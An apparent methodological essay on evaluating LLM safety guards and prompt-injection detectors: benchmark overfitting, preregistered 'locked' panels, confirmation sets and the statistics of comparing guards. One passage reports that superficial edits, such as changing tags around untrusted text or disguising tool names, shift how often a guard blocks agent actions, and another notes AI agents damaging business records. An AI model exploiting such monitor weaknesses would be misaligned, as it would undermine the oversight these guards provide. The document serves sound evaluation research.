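In the coin-toss experiment, with a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout's answers were off by at most about 0.04. The mathematical guarantee is much harder to use because the theorem, taken literally, requires about 4.5 million holdout items to check 20 models to within five points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. But Dwork and colleagues don't intend the values in the proof for direct use, and Thresholdout worked in their experiment with 10,000 items.

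A guard trained on other datasets will also usually have a benchmark score that differs from its training score for ordinary reasons, and each large difference uses up some of the budget. The theorem holds with any other estimate in place of the training score, so a separate development set from the benchmark's own source would work better.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine-learning competitions. The host keeps the test labels hidden and remembers the best score so far:

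1. A competitor submits predictions, and the host scores them privately.
2. If the score beats the previous best by a set margin, the host publishes it and it becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise, the host repeats the old best score.

One version of the Ladder reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. Competitors therefore can't learn from small ups and downs. If two guards differed in correctness on 10% of 500 prompts, the new one would need a lead of about 1.4 points.

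Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack that needs no knowledge of the items. The attacker submits many random sets of yes-or-no labels, keeps the sets that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote for each item. With 4,000 hidden labels, ordinary scoring made the result look much better than chance, while the Ladder's score was only slightly inflated. The Ladder also barely changed the rankings when they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, which had little overfitting to correct.

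Neither method can protect a public guard benchmark, because anyone with the labels can score a guard as often as they like. The methods would suit a program such as NIST's, which keeps its test data hidden.

### What happened to the image benchmarks

To check whether years of reuse had made the most popular image benchmarks unreliable, as one would expect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy on the new sets was 3% to 15% lower for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% lower for ImageNet.

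Reuse of the old test sets was probably not the main cause of the drop in accuracy, because the models stayed in almost the same order. If developers had mostly been fitting the old test sets, their later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Small changes in how the researchers selected images shifted ImageNet accuracy by as much as 14 points, so the new images were probably harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a bias in how the new images had been matched to the old ones. Correcting it left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

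*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports similar evidence from Kaggle contests, where public rankings predicted the rankings on private data remarkably well.

This is good evidence that heavy reuse did less harm than many researchers feared, but it concerns rankings more than scores. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse might have raised every model's accuracy by about the same amount without changing their order. That inflation would matter to someone who needs to know how many harmful prompts a guard will miss.

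### Do small guard benchmarks hold up as well?

Guard benchmarks are much smaller than ImageNet, so their size protects them much less against inflated scores. Mania and colleagues calculated that researchers could fix more than 250,000 models in advance, test them all on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, and have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of its true value. With 500 harmful prompts, the margin would be about nine points. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) finds little cause for concern about non-adaptive testing with at least ten thousand items, but HarmBench has 400 and WildGuardTest has 1,725.

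Theory suggests that a reused test set is harder to overfit when there are many classes, as *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) notes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, whereas most guard benchmarks have two.

Choosing among similar models inflates the score somewhat less. Pairs of the 66 ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues studied were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Guards built on the same language models and datasets may also be similar, though nobody seems to have measured how much this reduces the inflation.

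Another possible protection is that developers may react only to clear improvements, in effect running the Ladder on themselves. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that this works less well when a benchmark returns several scores, as guard evaluations usually do. In a deliberate attack on the Open LLM benchmark, the gap between leaderboard and held-out scores reached 11.9 points when the attacker saw results for separate tasks, against 3.5 when the attacker saw only new records in the overall average. (These are 90th-percentile figures, and ordinary developers aren't trying to exploit the feedback.)

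The closest evidence for guards comes from Fregonara and colleagues, who trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three small text-classification tasks. For each model type, they drew 30 random combinations of settings and compared choosing the best one on validation data with choosing it on the test set. On the text tasks, choosing on the test set gave a reliably higher score after only three combinations, compared with about 15 on CIFAR-10. But the inflation was often small compared with other sources of noise, and the rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set.

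That last condition often fails in guard papers, where developers tune their own guard but run competitors as released. A lead of two or three points on a few hundred harmful prompts could then come entirely from selection. A developer with 1,000 harmful prompts can avoid this by making every choice on 500 and reporting results only on the other 500, with related prompts kept in the same half. The interval around the score will be about 1.4 times as wide as with all 1,000 prompts, but the score will be a fair estimate for similar prompts. This works only once, because any change made after seeing the second half turns it into development data, so a confirmation set must be locked.

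## How is an evaluation panel locked before the results are known?

A lock is a dated record that fixes an evaluation plan in advance. Once an evaluator publishes it, readers can compare the results with the plan and see whether anyone dropped an unfavorable benchmark, moved a threshold or switched metrics.

The steps below for making a lock come from separate studies, including some about AI agents, compressed language models and gene experiments.

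### The order of work

A workable order is:

1. Freeze every guard in the comparison, including its threshold and prompt template.
2. Choose candidate benchmarks by a written rule, such as "every public English prompt benchmark with at least 200 human-labelled items in each class".
3. Check the items and labels, and remove overlap with training data, without looking at any guard's output.
4. Write the lock, and test the scoring code on other data.
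5. Publish the lock, or a hash of it, somewhere that records the date.
6. Score every guard once and save every verdict.
7. Log every departure from the plan, with its date and reason.

A developer who wants a confirmation set for a new guard has to reserve the data before development begins and keep it out of training.

Freezing a guard means freezing everything its verdicts depend on. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activations of the language model they protect. They kept each probe and its threshold fixed but replaced the language model with a related release. In the worst case, the false positive rate (FPR) rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the area under the ROC curve fell by only 0.0058. A record of the probe's weights alone would have missed the change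 of language model. Shire and Kim pinned both language models in every pair to exact revisions.

Their study also shows the value of a written selection rule. No rule survives for how they chose the model updates in their first phase, where the FPR at least doubled in 8 of 9 cases. For the second phase, they set a rule before any evaluation score existed, and the FPR at least doubled or halved in only 3 of 9 cases. The selection method may not explain the difference, since the phases also used different kinds of update and different input formats. But readers can at least rule out that they picked the second phase's nine updates based on the results.

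Testing the scoring code beforehand matters because fixing it later can mean restarting part of the evaluation. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often AI agents damage business records, using some models for development and holding others out for the final run. The protocol allowed no contact with the held-out models before that run, not even to debug a single case. Fixing the test software after a held-out model had run would void that model's held-out status, and that part of the test would restart on a fresh model.

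When a comparison is about a particular guard, the evaluator can't substitute a fresh guard and would need fresh items instead. Producing those takes much more work than first running the whole program on development items, with a dummy guard that returns every kind of answer, including garbled ones.

An evaluator who scores the guards once and saves every verdict can calculate the planned metrics without running the guards again. A planned analysis can still be missed. In *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?*, a locked study of predicting the effects of switching off genes, Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) closed their test data before running one of their four planned analyses on it. They later ran that analysis on training and validation data only, and reported the question about the test data as unresolved.

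### Publishing a hash and a date

An evaluator who wants to keep the lock private until the results are out, for instance because it contains the test prompts, can publish its SHA-256 hash instead. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but if the evaluator later changes one character of the lock, the new text will no longer match the hash.

A plain hash does not reliably hide short or familiar text. Someone with a copy of a public dataset could hash every prompt in it and see which ones match. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to each item before hashing it, and publishing the strings only when the items become public.

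The date the panel was locked needs separate evidence. The date on a commit, a saved change in a code repository, normally comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. A public registry or a timestamp from a service the evaluator doesn't control is better evidence.

### What the lock has to fix

After seeing the scores, an evaluator can still decide anything the lock left open. The HiveTraceGuard-Pro report contains several examples of how much such choices matter, although its developers disclose these choices and there is no sign that they exploited them.

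The scoring software is easy to overlook. Oblakov and colleagues ran the same guard on the same 945 responses through two evaluation programs, and one recorded 15 more false positives and one more missed harmful response than the other. Because only 61 of the responses were harmful, these differences lowered F1 from 0.756 to 0.671. A lock should therefore name the exact version of the scoring code as well as the guard.

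How scores are combined can also change the ranking. Oblakov and colleagues rank 35 guards by the geometric mean of their scores on 19 groups of benchmarks, which puts HiveTraceGuard-Pro third. Three of those groups are internal sets that the team wrote and used during development, and without them the guard ranks fifth.

Some guards return answers that the program can't read as either safe or unsafe. Oblakov and colleagues grade each guard only on items where it gave a usable verdict. That made no difference to their own guard, which failed on 3 of 77,643 requests, but it could inflate the score of a less reliable one. If a guard gives unreadable answers to 50 of 500 harmful prompts and flags 405 of the other 450, its recall is 0.90 when the evaluator drops the unreadable answers and 0.81 when the evaluator counts them as misses.

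The lock should record thresholds as numbers. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data before scoring any of the stress tests. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times with different random seeds, and choosing thresholds this way gave values from 0.01 to 0.904. Someone who knew only the selection rule could hardly have guessed a given copy's threshold.

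A lock for a small, made-up comparison of two guards could look like this:

| Entry | What the evaluator writes |
|---|---|
| Date | 12 January, version 1 |
| Guards | Guard A, weights at revision 4f1c09e; guard B, hosted version dated 1 December |
| Panel | Benchmark P, release 1.2 (400 harmful and 500 safe prompts); benchmark Q, release 3 (120 harmful and 110 safe) |
| Items | List of 1,130 identifiers, with a hash of each prompt and its label |
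| Exclusions | 48 items removed before this lock: 31 duplicates, and 17 that overlap guard A's training data. Guard B's training data unknown |
| Prompt format | Each guard's published template, with the text as the user's message; scoring code at revision 90ab3d2 |
| Thresholds | Guard A: 0.42, chosen on development data; guard B: the vendor's own label |
| Unusable verdicts | One retry after a network failure; any other unreadable answer counts as an error |
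| Metrics | Recall and FPR with 95% intervals; F1 for the unsafe class |
| Aggregation | Each benchmark separately, then the unweighted mean of the two |
| Main comparison | Guard A's mean recall minus guard B's, with both FPRs alongside |
| Scoring | One run per guard, starting on 19 January; every verdict saved |
| Amendments | Added below, never edited in, each stating whether anyone had seen results |

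A confirmatory claim would also need entries for the hypothesis, the margin and the error rate, but this record settles most disputes over the results without them. If guard B's vendor later complains that benchmark Q has too much weight, readers can see that the evaluator chose the weights before knowing which guard they would favour.

### HiveTraceGuard-Pro's confirmation set

The HiveTraceGuard-Pro report also contains a rare example of a confirmation set for a guard. Three other internal sets influenced which versions of the guard Oblakov and colleagues accepted. They didn't record how often they consulted each one, and they warn that the results on those sets may be optimistic. They reserved a fourth set, the confirmation set, before development began and didn't use it for any decision about the guard. After finalizing the release version, they scored it on that set once and changed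 nothing afterwards.

The set contains 156 dialogues in Russian. Every user message is an attack: 120 jailbreaks, 22 prompt injections, 13 requests for harmful content and one attempt to extract data. Each dialogue also has a response with its own label, harmful for 85 and safe for 71. The last column below gives the same error rate on two development sets, first the main Russian set and then Aegis 2.0.

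| Items | Flagged | Error rate (95% interval) | On the development sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 attacking requests | 142 | 0.090 missed (0.054 to 0.145) | 0.114 and 0.206 |
| 85 harmful responses | 66 | 0.224 missed (0.148 to 0.323) | 0.180 and 0.193 |
| 71 safe responses | 40 | 0.563 wrongly flagged (0.448 to 0.673) | 0.043 and 0.193 |

On the main development set, the guard wrongly flagged about one safe response in 23, but on the reserved set it flagged more than half. Chance can't account for this, since the reserved set's interval starts at 0.448, well above the upper ends of both development intervals (0.058 and 0.234). The guard's F1 on the reserved responses was 0.691, slightly worse than the 0.705 it would get by flagging every response.

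A fault in the scoring program is also an unlikely explanation. In the same run, the team rescored the three development sets and reproduced all 18 summary figures to ten decimal places.

Overuse of the development sets may not explain the whole gap. The safe responses in the reserved set are unusual because the model stays in character during a role-play jailbreak without saying anything harmful, and the guard may be bad at classifying such text. When classifying requests, the guard missed fewer attacks in the reserved set than in either development set, which overfitting to those sets wouldn't explain. Oblakov and colleagues therefore call the test an out-of-development check, not a direct estimate of selection bias.

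The set also contains no harmless requests, so it can't show how often the guard would block an ordinary user. The team left the set out of its overlap audit, so some of the dialogues could have been in the training data.

The test also used an older input format that gave the guard each response alone, as if a user had written it. In normal use, the guard would receive the response as the assistant's turn in a conversation, so its FPR in deployment may be higher or lower than 0.563.

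Even with these limits, the reserved set was useful because it revealed a serious weakness that was barely visible in the development results. The team published that finding. But the set and the evaluation code remain internal, so readers have to take the team's word that it reserved the set in time and scored it only once.

### How much of the order can a reader check?

Papers use words such as "frozen", "locked" and "preregistered" for quite different levels of protection.

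A frozen dataset is the weakest of these. In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim publish a file of SHA-256 checksums, hashes that let anyone confirm they have the original data. They say this makes any later adjustment of the splits detectable, which is true of changes made after the checksums came out. But they distribute the checksums with the finished benchmark, so no one can use them to tell whether the data changed between the first scores and publication.

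Some researchers freeze the test after seeing related results. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether superficial edits change the verdicts of guards that approve or block an AI agent's actions. They chose 64 actions, balanced between safe and unsafe, and fixed both the panel and every edit before making 960 calls to a guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing a tag around untrusted text lowered the share of blocked actions by 8.33 percentage points, and disguising the names of the agent's tools raised it by 11.46 points.

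Their freeze prevented them from picking actions whose edited versions gave striking results, but not from picking a promising guard. Of seven configurations, they chose Haiku because its verdicts on safe actions had the strongest association with the tag. They state that "frozen" doesn't mean preregistered or representative, since they had already seen the labels and earlier guard outputs. After the Haiku result, they added a second guard, based on GPT-5.6 Luna, before seeing any valid output from it. The same two edits changed its blocking rate by 0.00 and 1.04 points.

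Shoeibi and Yousefi went further by using an internal lock. They wrote down their hypotheses, controls and decision rules in advance, and their program saved its choice of model before it scored any test labels. They explain that "pre-registered" in their paper refers to an internal document, not an outside registry. The execution log supports this order of events, but they produced the log themselves.

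Shire and Kim's probe study has the most detailed record of the group. Its registry has 137 entries, of which 107 state a prediction, and each counts as registered once they committed it to their own repository. They compared the times of those commits with the times of the results:

- For 83 of the 88 predictions behind claims in the paper, the commit came before the recorded run.
- For two, it didn't.
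- For three, the registry names no result file, so there is no run time to compare. Training for those experiments began about a minute after the commit, according to the clocks of two different machines.

They also admit that for two other predictions, rows 12 and 23 of the registry, the prediction and its result first appear in the same commit, so the repository can't show which came first. Neither prediction supports a claim in the main text. The repository is private. Its server log would be stronger evidence than the commit dates, but they offer it only on request.

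Publishing every entry lets readers see how the predictions turned out. Of the 107, 69 held, 32 failed in some way, and six were withdrawn, undefined or inconclusive. Shire and Kim judge that only 52 of the 69 successes were substantive, because the others followed from definitions or checked that the software worked. A high success rate in a registry can therefore partly reflect easy predictions. Shire and Kim later judged that at least 16 of the 24 predictions marked "failed" had predicted a larger effect than the data showed. Readers could not have discovered this optimism without the registry.

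### Amendments and ambiguous wording

Almost every plan runs into something unforeseen. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, handles this by adding dated amendments to the end of each frozen document and never editing the original text. Each amendment records whether anyone had inspected the results before the decision.

In one of those decisions, a single phrase changed the headline result. Singh audited published claims that compressed language models perform as well as the originals, and counted how many rested on tests with too few items. The frozen plan called for a margin of two percentage points, and also for "the claim's own margin when it states one". On the first pass, one of the 12 claims had too small a test. Singh then decided that the quoted phrase applied, which raised the count to five. A later ruling lowered it to four, which remained the published count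 for ten days.

But none of the audited sources had stated a margin. The program had instead used the largest difference each source reported, which is a result rather than a standard the source had set. Singh withdrew the decision, and the count returned to one of the 11 claims that could be assessed. The lock didn't prevent the mistake, but the original wording and every step were on record, so readers can see that the most dramatic figure came from a choice made after the first count.

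Khurdi had a similar ambiguity in its plan, which required a "pooled" miss rate above 0.5 across the combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage. The miss rate is the chance that a single test run looks clean. Only five held-out combinations caused damage. Counting each equally gives 0.575, which passes, while weighting them by their number of damaging runs gives 0.494, which fails. Khurdi reports both figures rather than choosing between them after seeing the data.

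A guard evaluator can avoid most of these problems by locking the scoring code along with the description. If the code has already produced a final table from made-up verdicts, phrases such as "average F1" have only one meaning.

Another problem is that researchers may not follow the rules they set. Khurdi's plan said that any combination with errors in more than 20% of its runs was invalid and needed rerunning. Two held-out combinations exceeded that limit, one with errors in 9 of 16 runs. Khurdi kept both and disclosed the breach. Because the plan was public, readers can decide whether to discount those results.

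An analysis run after the results are known can still be useful if its timing is clear. Shoeibi and Yousefi had planned to repeat their main test without genes that also appeared in the training data, but didn't do so until after they had seen the main results. They recorded this order and found that no figure changed by more than 0.014. Since they had specified in advance which genes to remove, they had little room to influence the outcome.

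### Limits of a lock

Locking a panel doesn't undo earlier leakage. If a guard was trained on HarmBench last year, a careful plan written today doesn't make HarmBench's items new to it. The plan still limits what the evaluator can do with the scores, but whether the items can be treated as unseen depends on the overlap search and on what is known about the guard's training.

A lock also cannot prove that nobody saw results before it was published. A developer can privately score several versions of a guard on a copy of the benchmark, choose the best one and then publish a lock. Someone can also publish the hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that gave the result they wanted. A registry that lists every plan under its author's name exposes the unrevealed plans. Private scoring is harder to rule out, especially when the benchmark data is public.

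An access log helps if someone other than the developer keeps it. It should record who opened the files, which guard and version ran on them, when it ran and what scores the developer received, including for runs that crashed. The log covers only the copy of the files that the keeper holds.

Locking also doesn't make a panel representative. The 156 dialogues in HiveTraceGuard-Pro's confirmation set would be just as narrow even with perfect proof of when the set was locked. Shire and Kim built the stress tests in PIDS-Bench to expose excessive blocking, and they warn that the block rates from these tests don't estimate how often a detector would block harmless text in deployment.

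A panel can be prospective for one guard but not for another. For example, an evaluator might write new test prompts in February, publish a hash of the lock on 1 April, and release the prompts with the results on 1 June.

| Guard | Could it have trained on the prompts? |
|---|---|
| Frozen on 15 January | No, because nobody had written them |
| Frozen on 10 May | Only through a private leak, because the hash doesn't reveal them |
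| Hosted guard, tested on 20 May and updated on 25 May | Not the tested version, but possibly the update, if the vendor kept the prompts |
| Frozen on 1 September | Yes |

A results page that keeps adding new guards to an old panel should therefore show each guard's freeze date next to the date when its makers could first have seen the items. For guards built on a language model, that model's training dates matter too. Without these dates, the September guard could appear to beat the January guard on equal terms.

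### After the panel has been opened

Once developers have studied a locked panel's results, the panel becomes a development set for whatever they build next. For example, if the HiveTraceGuard-Pro team tries to fix the false positives found in the 156 dialogues, it can't use those same dialogues for confirmation of the next version.

One solution is to reserve more data than the first test needs and open it in portions. Suppose a team has 1,000 harmful prompts in reserve and expects a recall of about 0.80. Scoring them all at once would give an interval of about ±2.5 points. Dividing them into four portions of 250 allows four separate tests, each with an interval of about ±5 points. Related prompts should stay in the same portion.

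Alternatively, the evaluator can refresh the panel with new items collected by the same procedure. The evaluator should decide in advance what triggers a refresh, such as a fixed date or a number of scoring rounds. Otherwise they may be tempted to replace the panel when a favoured guard starts to do badly.

New items may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the evaluator should run a few unchanged guards on both panels. If those guards all score about five points lower on the new panel, a new guard's lower score there doesn't mean it is worse than its predecessor. This comparison is less reliable if the unchanged guards trained on the old items, because some of their drop would come from losing that advantage.

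Keeping a panel unopened for long usually requires an outside custodian, an organisation that holds the items, runs the guards and returns only the scores. NIST's program for testing models on sequestered data works this way. A custodian can also keep the access log and limit how often a developer submits.

The custodian still has to run the guard on the prompts. If the vendor hands over the model's weights, the prompts can stay on the custodian's computers. If the guard runs only as an online service, the vendor receives the prompts, so the custodian should treat them as opened for that vendor.

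Secrecy also conflicts with reproducibility. Anyone can rerun PIDS-Bench, but they can also train on it. Because the HiveTraceGuard-Pro team keeps its confirmation set private, outsiders can't train on it, but they also can't check the 71 "safe" labels that the report's most striking result depends on.

Shire and Kim's probe study offers a partial compromise by releasing its data splits as item identifiers and hashes, without any prompt text. Other researchers can then rebuild the splits from the original datasets. This avoids redistributing harmful text, but it works only because those datasets are public, so it doesn't hide the test from guard developers.

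For private items, the evaluator can release information in stages. At the lock, the evaluator publishes a separate hash for each item but withholds the item's random string. With the results, the evaluator publishes every guard's verdict and the correct label for each item, under a meaningless identifier. Readers can then recompute every score and interval without seeing a prompt. Singh's audit suggests that few evaluators release even this much information. Of 16 eligible claims about compressed models, none came with item-by-item outputs for the tasks it relied on.

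The evaluator can also publish a random tenth of the items immediately so that outsiders can look for wrong labels. That tenth then counts as opened. The rest can follow when the panel is retired, and anyone can then check it against the original hashes. Until then, readers have to trust the evaluator or custodian about the remaining labels.

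## When does a result support an estimate, and when a confirmatory claim?

A lock fixes how an evaluator will measure a set of guards. What the results can support depends on what else the evaluator wrote down beforehand. An estimation-only report gives values with intervals, such as a recall of 84% with a 95% interval of 81% to 87%, and leaves readers to decide what follows. A confirmatory claim answers a yes-or-no question, and the evaluator has to settle five more things before seeing any results:

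- Hypothesis: the exact statement under test, such as "guard A is more accurate than guard B on this panel".
- Margin: how large a difference has to be to count, or which limit a rate has to stay under.
- Error rate: how often the evaluator is willing to pass a false hypothesis, usually 5%.
- Number of items: enough to give a true hypothesis a good chance of passing.
- Multiple comparisons: how the standard tightens when there are several tests.

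A locked panel without these entries still produces trustworthy estimates. But if the evaluator sees which guard scored highest and then tests whether that guard is better, the test's stated error rate is no longer valid.

### The interval around a single rate

The usual approximation for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), fails when a rate is close to 0 or 1. The problem arose in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compared 33 systems, some of them dedicated guards and others general-purpose language models prompted to act as guards. One guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, flagged none of 300 harmless prompts, so the formula gives 0 ± 0, which wrongly implies that the guard's false positive rate is known exactly.

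They used the Wilson interval instead:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 0 out of 300 it runs from 0 to 1.3%. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, notes that this interval always stays between 0 and 1 and that statisticians recommend it for small samples.

The 1.3% applies only to prompts like those 300, from which Waibl and colleagues deliberately excluded borderline cases. On Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, a guard from the same Qwen family flagged 46% of the items labelled safe, although many of those labels are doubtful.

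The formula also assumes that the items are independent. One of the jailbreak sets in *BELLS-O* has more than 8,000 harmful prompts, but they are all disguised versions of ten requests. Waibl and colleagues calculate that this makes the variance about 53 times as large, so the set provides about as much information as 155 independent prompts. The harmless prompts in that set all wrap the same sentence, and Waibl and colleagues give no interval for them.

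### Two guards on the same items

Suppose an evaluator runs guards A and B on the same 1,000 items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| A wrong | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Guard A's accuracy is 87% and guard B's is 85% on the same 1,000 items. Both guards were right or both were wrong on 900 of these, so only the other 100 carry information about which is better, and they split 60 to 40 in A's favor. The guards' separate intervals, about ±2 points each, overlap, but that isn't enough to conclude that the evaluator can't tell them apart.

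If b is the number of items that only A got right and c the number that only B got right, the difference in accuracy has the 95% interval

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here is 2 points ± 1.96, or 0.04 to 3.96. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of items would give −1.0 to 5.0. As *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* explains for its own comparisons, an unpaired test on the same items is both invalid and less likely to find a real difference.

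McNemar's test computes a p-value from the same 100 items. If the guards were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40. The statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c) = 400/100 = 4, which gives p = 0.046. That is below 0.05, so guard A passes if this was the only planned test.

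The 60–40 split only just passes, and only under the uncorrected version of the test. A common correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it, raises p to 0.057. The exact version, which treats the outcomes as 100 coin tosses, also gives 0.057. All three versions are in use. Young used the uncorrected formula to compare ten guards, and Waibl and colleagues used the corrected one for all but very small counts. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small coding models, preregistered the exact test while acknowledging that it is conservative. The lock therefore has to specify the version, or an evaluator with a 60–40 split can choose whether to pass.

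An interval and a p-value can disagree for a similar reason. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) warns that an interval can barely exclude zero while the p-value is slightly above 0.05 if the two are calculated with different methods. In the example, the interval of 0.04 to 3.96 excludes zero, but two of the three tests fail. The plan should state which of these results decides the claim.

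### One planned test or one of ten

If an evaluator compares ten pairs of equally good guards at the 0.05 level, and the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one pair will appear to differ. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For ten tests the threshold is 0.005, so guard A's p-value of 0.046 is no longer significant. The guards and the 1,000 items are the same, but the result is weaker evidence because a p-value this low is more likely to occur by chance in ten tests than in one.

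Ten comparisons is a small number for a guard benchmark, since five guards make ten pairs. Young's ten guards make 45 pairs, which lowers the threshold to 0.0011.

*BELLS-O* contains a real case that closely resembles the worked example. On 1,000 harmful responses, the small general-purpose model Ministral 3B caught 40 that the guard PolyGuard-Qwen missed, and missed 23 that PolyGuard-Qwen caught. The difference is 1.70 points, with an interval of 0.15 to 3.25 and p = 0.044. Waibl and colleagues tested all ten pairs among the five systems with the highest recall, so they needed a p-value below 0.005 and reported no significant difference.

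Of 1,100 harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 34 that PolyGuard-Qwen missed and missed 12 that PolyGuard-Qwen caught. That 2.00-point lead in recall counted as significant (p = 0.002). Its 1.91-point lead over Ministral did not (p = 0.018), because those two models disagreed on more prompts (46 to 25).

Qwen3Guard's two significant leads are still not fully confirmatory, because Waibl and colleagues picked the top five models using scores on the same prompts they then used to compare them. They point out that neither lead would remain significant after correcting for all 276 possible pairs. To confirm one of them, an evaluator would have to name the pair now and test it on new prompts.

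The Holm correction is less strict than Bonferroni and gives the same protection. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first failure. With ten tests, 0.046 could pass only if it were the largest p-value and the other nine had passed.

Researchers correcting for multiple comparisons have to decide which tests to group together, and reasonable people differ about that. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals a guardrail is really responsible for, corrects its 54 comparisons within groups of related questions instead of across the whole paper, and 24 remain significant. It argues that unrelated questions don't need a shared correction, and that pooling them would hide real effects for no benefit. The argument is sound, but the lock should specify the groups, because an evaluator who draws them after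 seeing the p-values can keep a favourite result significant by putting it in a small group.

It is often easier to name one main comparison and treat the rest as leads for later work. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle false information in their input, names a single comparison on one model as its primary test. It labels all other significance markers exploratory and doesn't correct them for multiple comparisons.

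### How large a difference matters

A test against zero can show only whether there is any difference between the guards. A company that would have to retrain staff and rewrite software to switch guards may care only about a lead of at least one point. Guard A's interval starts at 0.04 points, so the evaluator can't claim a lead that large. If the guards kept disagreeing at the same rate and A's lead stayed at 2 points, raising the lower end of the interval to 1 point would take about 3,800 items.

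The opposite mistake is to treat a significant difference as an important one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how the software around a language model affects its safety scores, and set a margin of ±2 points within which two set-ups would count as equivalent. One set-up's effect was significant after correction (p = 0.017) but fell within the margin. The effect is probably real but, by the study's standard, too small to matter.

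A margin applies to the whole interval or to one end of it. In one test from *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026), Bi, Pinilla and Zhu asked whether a machine-learned rule should replace a laboratory's fixed plan for follow-up measurements. They required the upper bound on the share of mistaken picks to be at most 35%. They counted 206 of the rule's 595 picks as mistaken, or 34.6%. That is under the limit, but the upper bound was 38.0%, so they kept the fixed plan. Confirming a rate this close to its limit takes a very large sample. At the same error rate, the rule would have needed about 43,000 picks to pass.

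A single margin is rarely enough to test a guard. Ministral's possible lead in recall over PolyGuard-Qwen came with an FPR of 6.9%, compared with 0.3% for PolyGuard-Qwen. A hypothesis about recall should therefore include a limit on FPR, because otherwise a guard can pass by flagging more inputs, harmful or not.

The evaluator also has to check in advance that the test has a fair chance of succeeding. Suppose guard A really is 2 points more accurate than guard B and the two disagree on 10% of items:

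| | Single planned test (0.05) | One of ten tests (0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing with 1,000 items | 52% | 21% |
| Items needed for an 80% chance | About 1,960 | About 3,330 |

Most benchmarks that guard developers use have fewer than 2,000 items, so evaluators can expect a planned test to miss a real 2-point lead about half the time.

### How many harmless items?

Putting a limit on one guard's error rate usually takes fewer items than ranking two guards. Suppose the plan requires 95% confidence that a guard's FPR is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false positives among n harmless items would be 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 59, so the minimum is 59 items with no false positives.

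Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from July, gives the general formula:

n = ⌈ln φ / ln(1 − p)⌉

where p is the rate to rule out, φ is the accepted chance of a clean result if the true rate is p, and the brackets mean rounding up. Kaur writes about harmful outputs from language models, but the arithmetic is the same for false positives or missed attacks. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 items, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

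The minimum of 59 items is a poor choice of sample size because a single false positive defeats the claim. A good guard with a true FPR of 1% has only a 55% chance of producing none. With 181 items, the plan can allow up to four false positives and still keep the upper bound below 5%, and the same guard passes 96% of the time. The evaluator has to choose between these plans before scoring, because adding items after an early false positive until the total looks acceptable raises the error rate above 5%.

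The 5% is a convention. Kaur instead derives a standard of proof from how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a regulator considers deploying an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. A clean result then has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, each clean prompt multiplies those odds by 0.99/0.995, so the regulator needs 915 clean prompts. The 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, would cut the odds by a factor of about 14. If "unsafe" means 0.1% and "safe" means 0.05%, the regulator needs 9,204.

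This makes the standard depend on the decision, but it requires numbers that people will argue about. Regulators and developers are unlikely to agree on how harmful a delay would be. If they write their numbers into the plan, at least everyone can see how much the conclusion depends on those numbers.

Related items raise all these requirements. Kaur uses the standard correction, which multiplies the required number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten items per template and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so as a rough guide the 59 harmless items become about 112. Kaur counts a hundred attacks as one trial if one person sends them all and adapts each to the guard's last response, and a second trial requires someone to start again from scratch.

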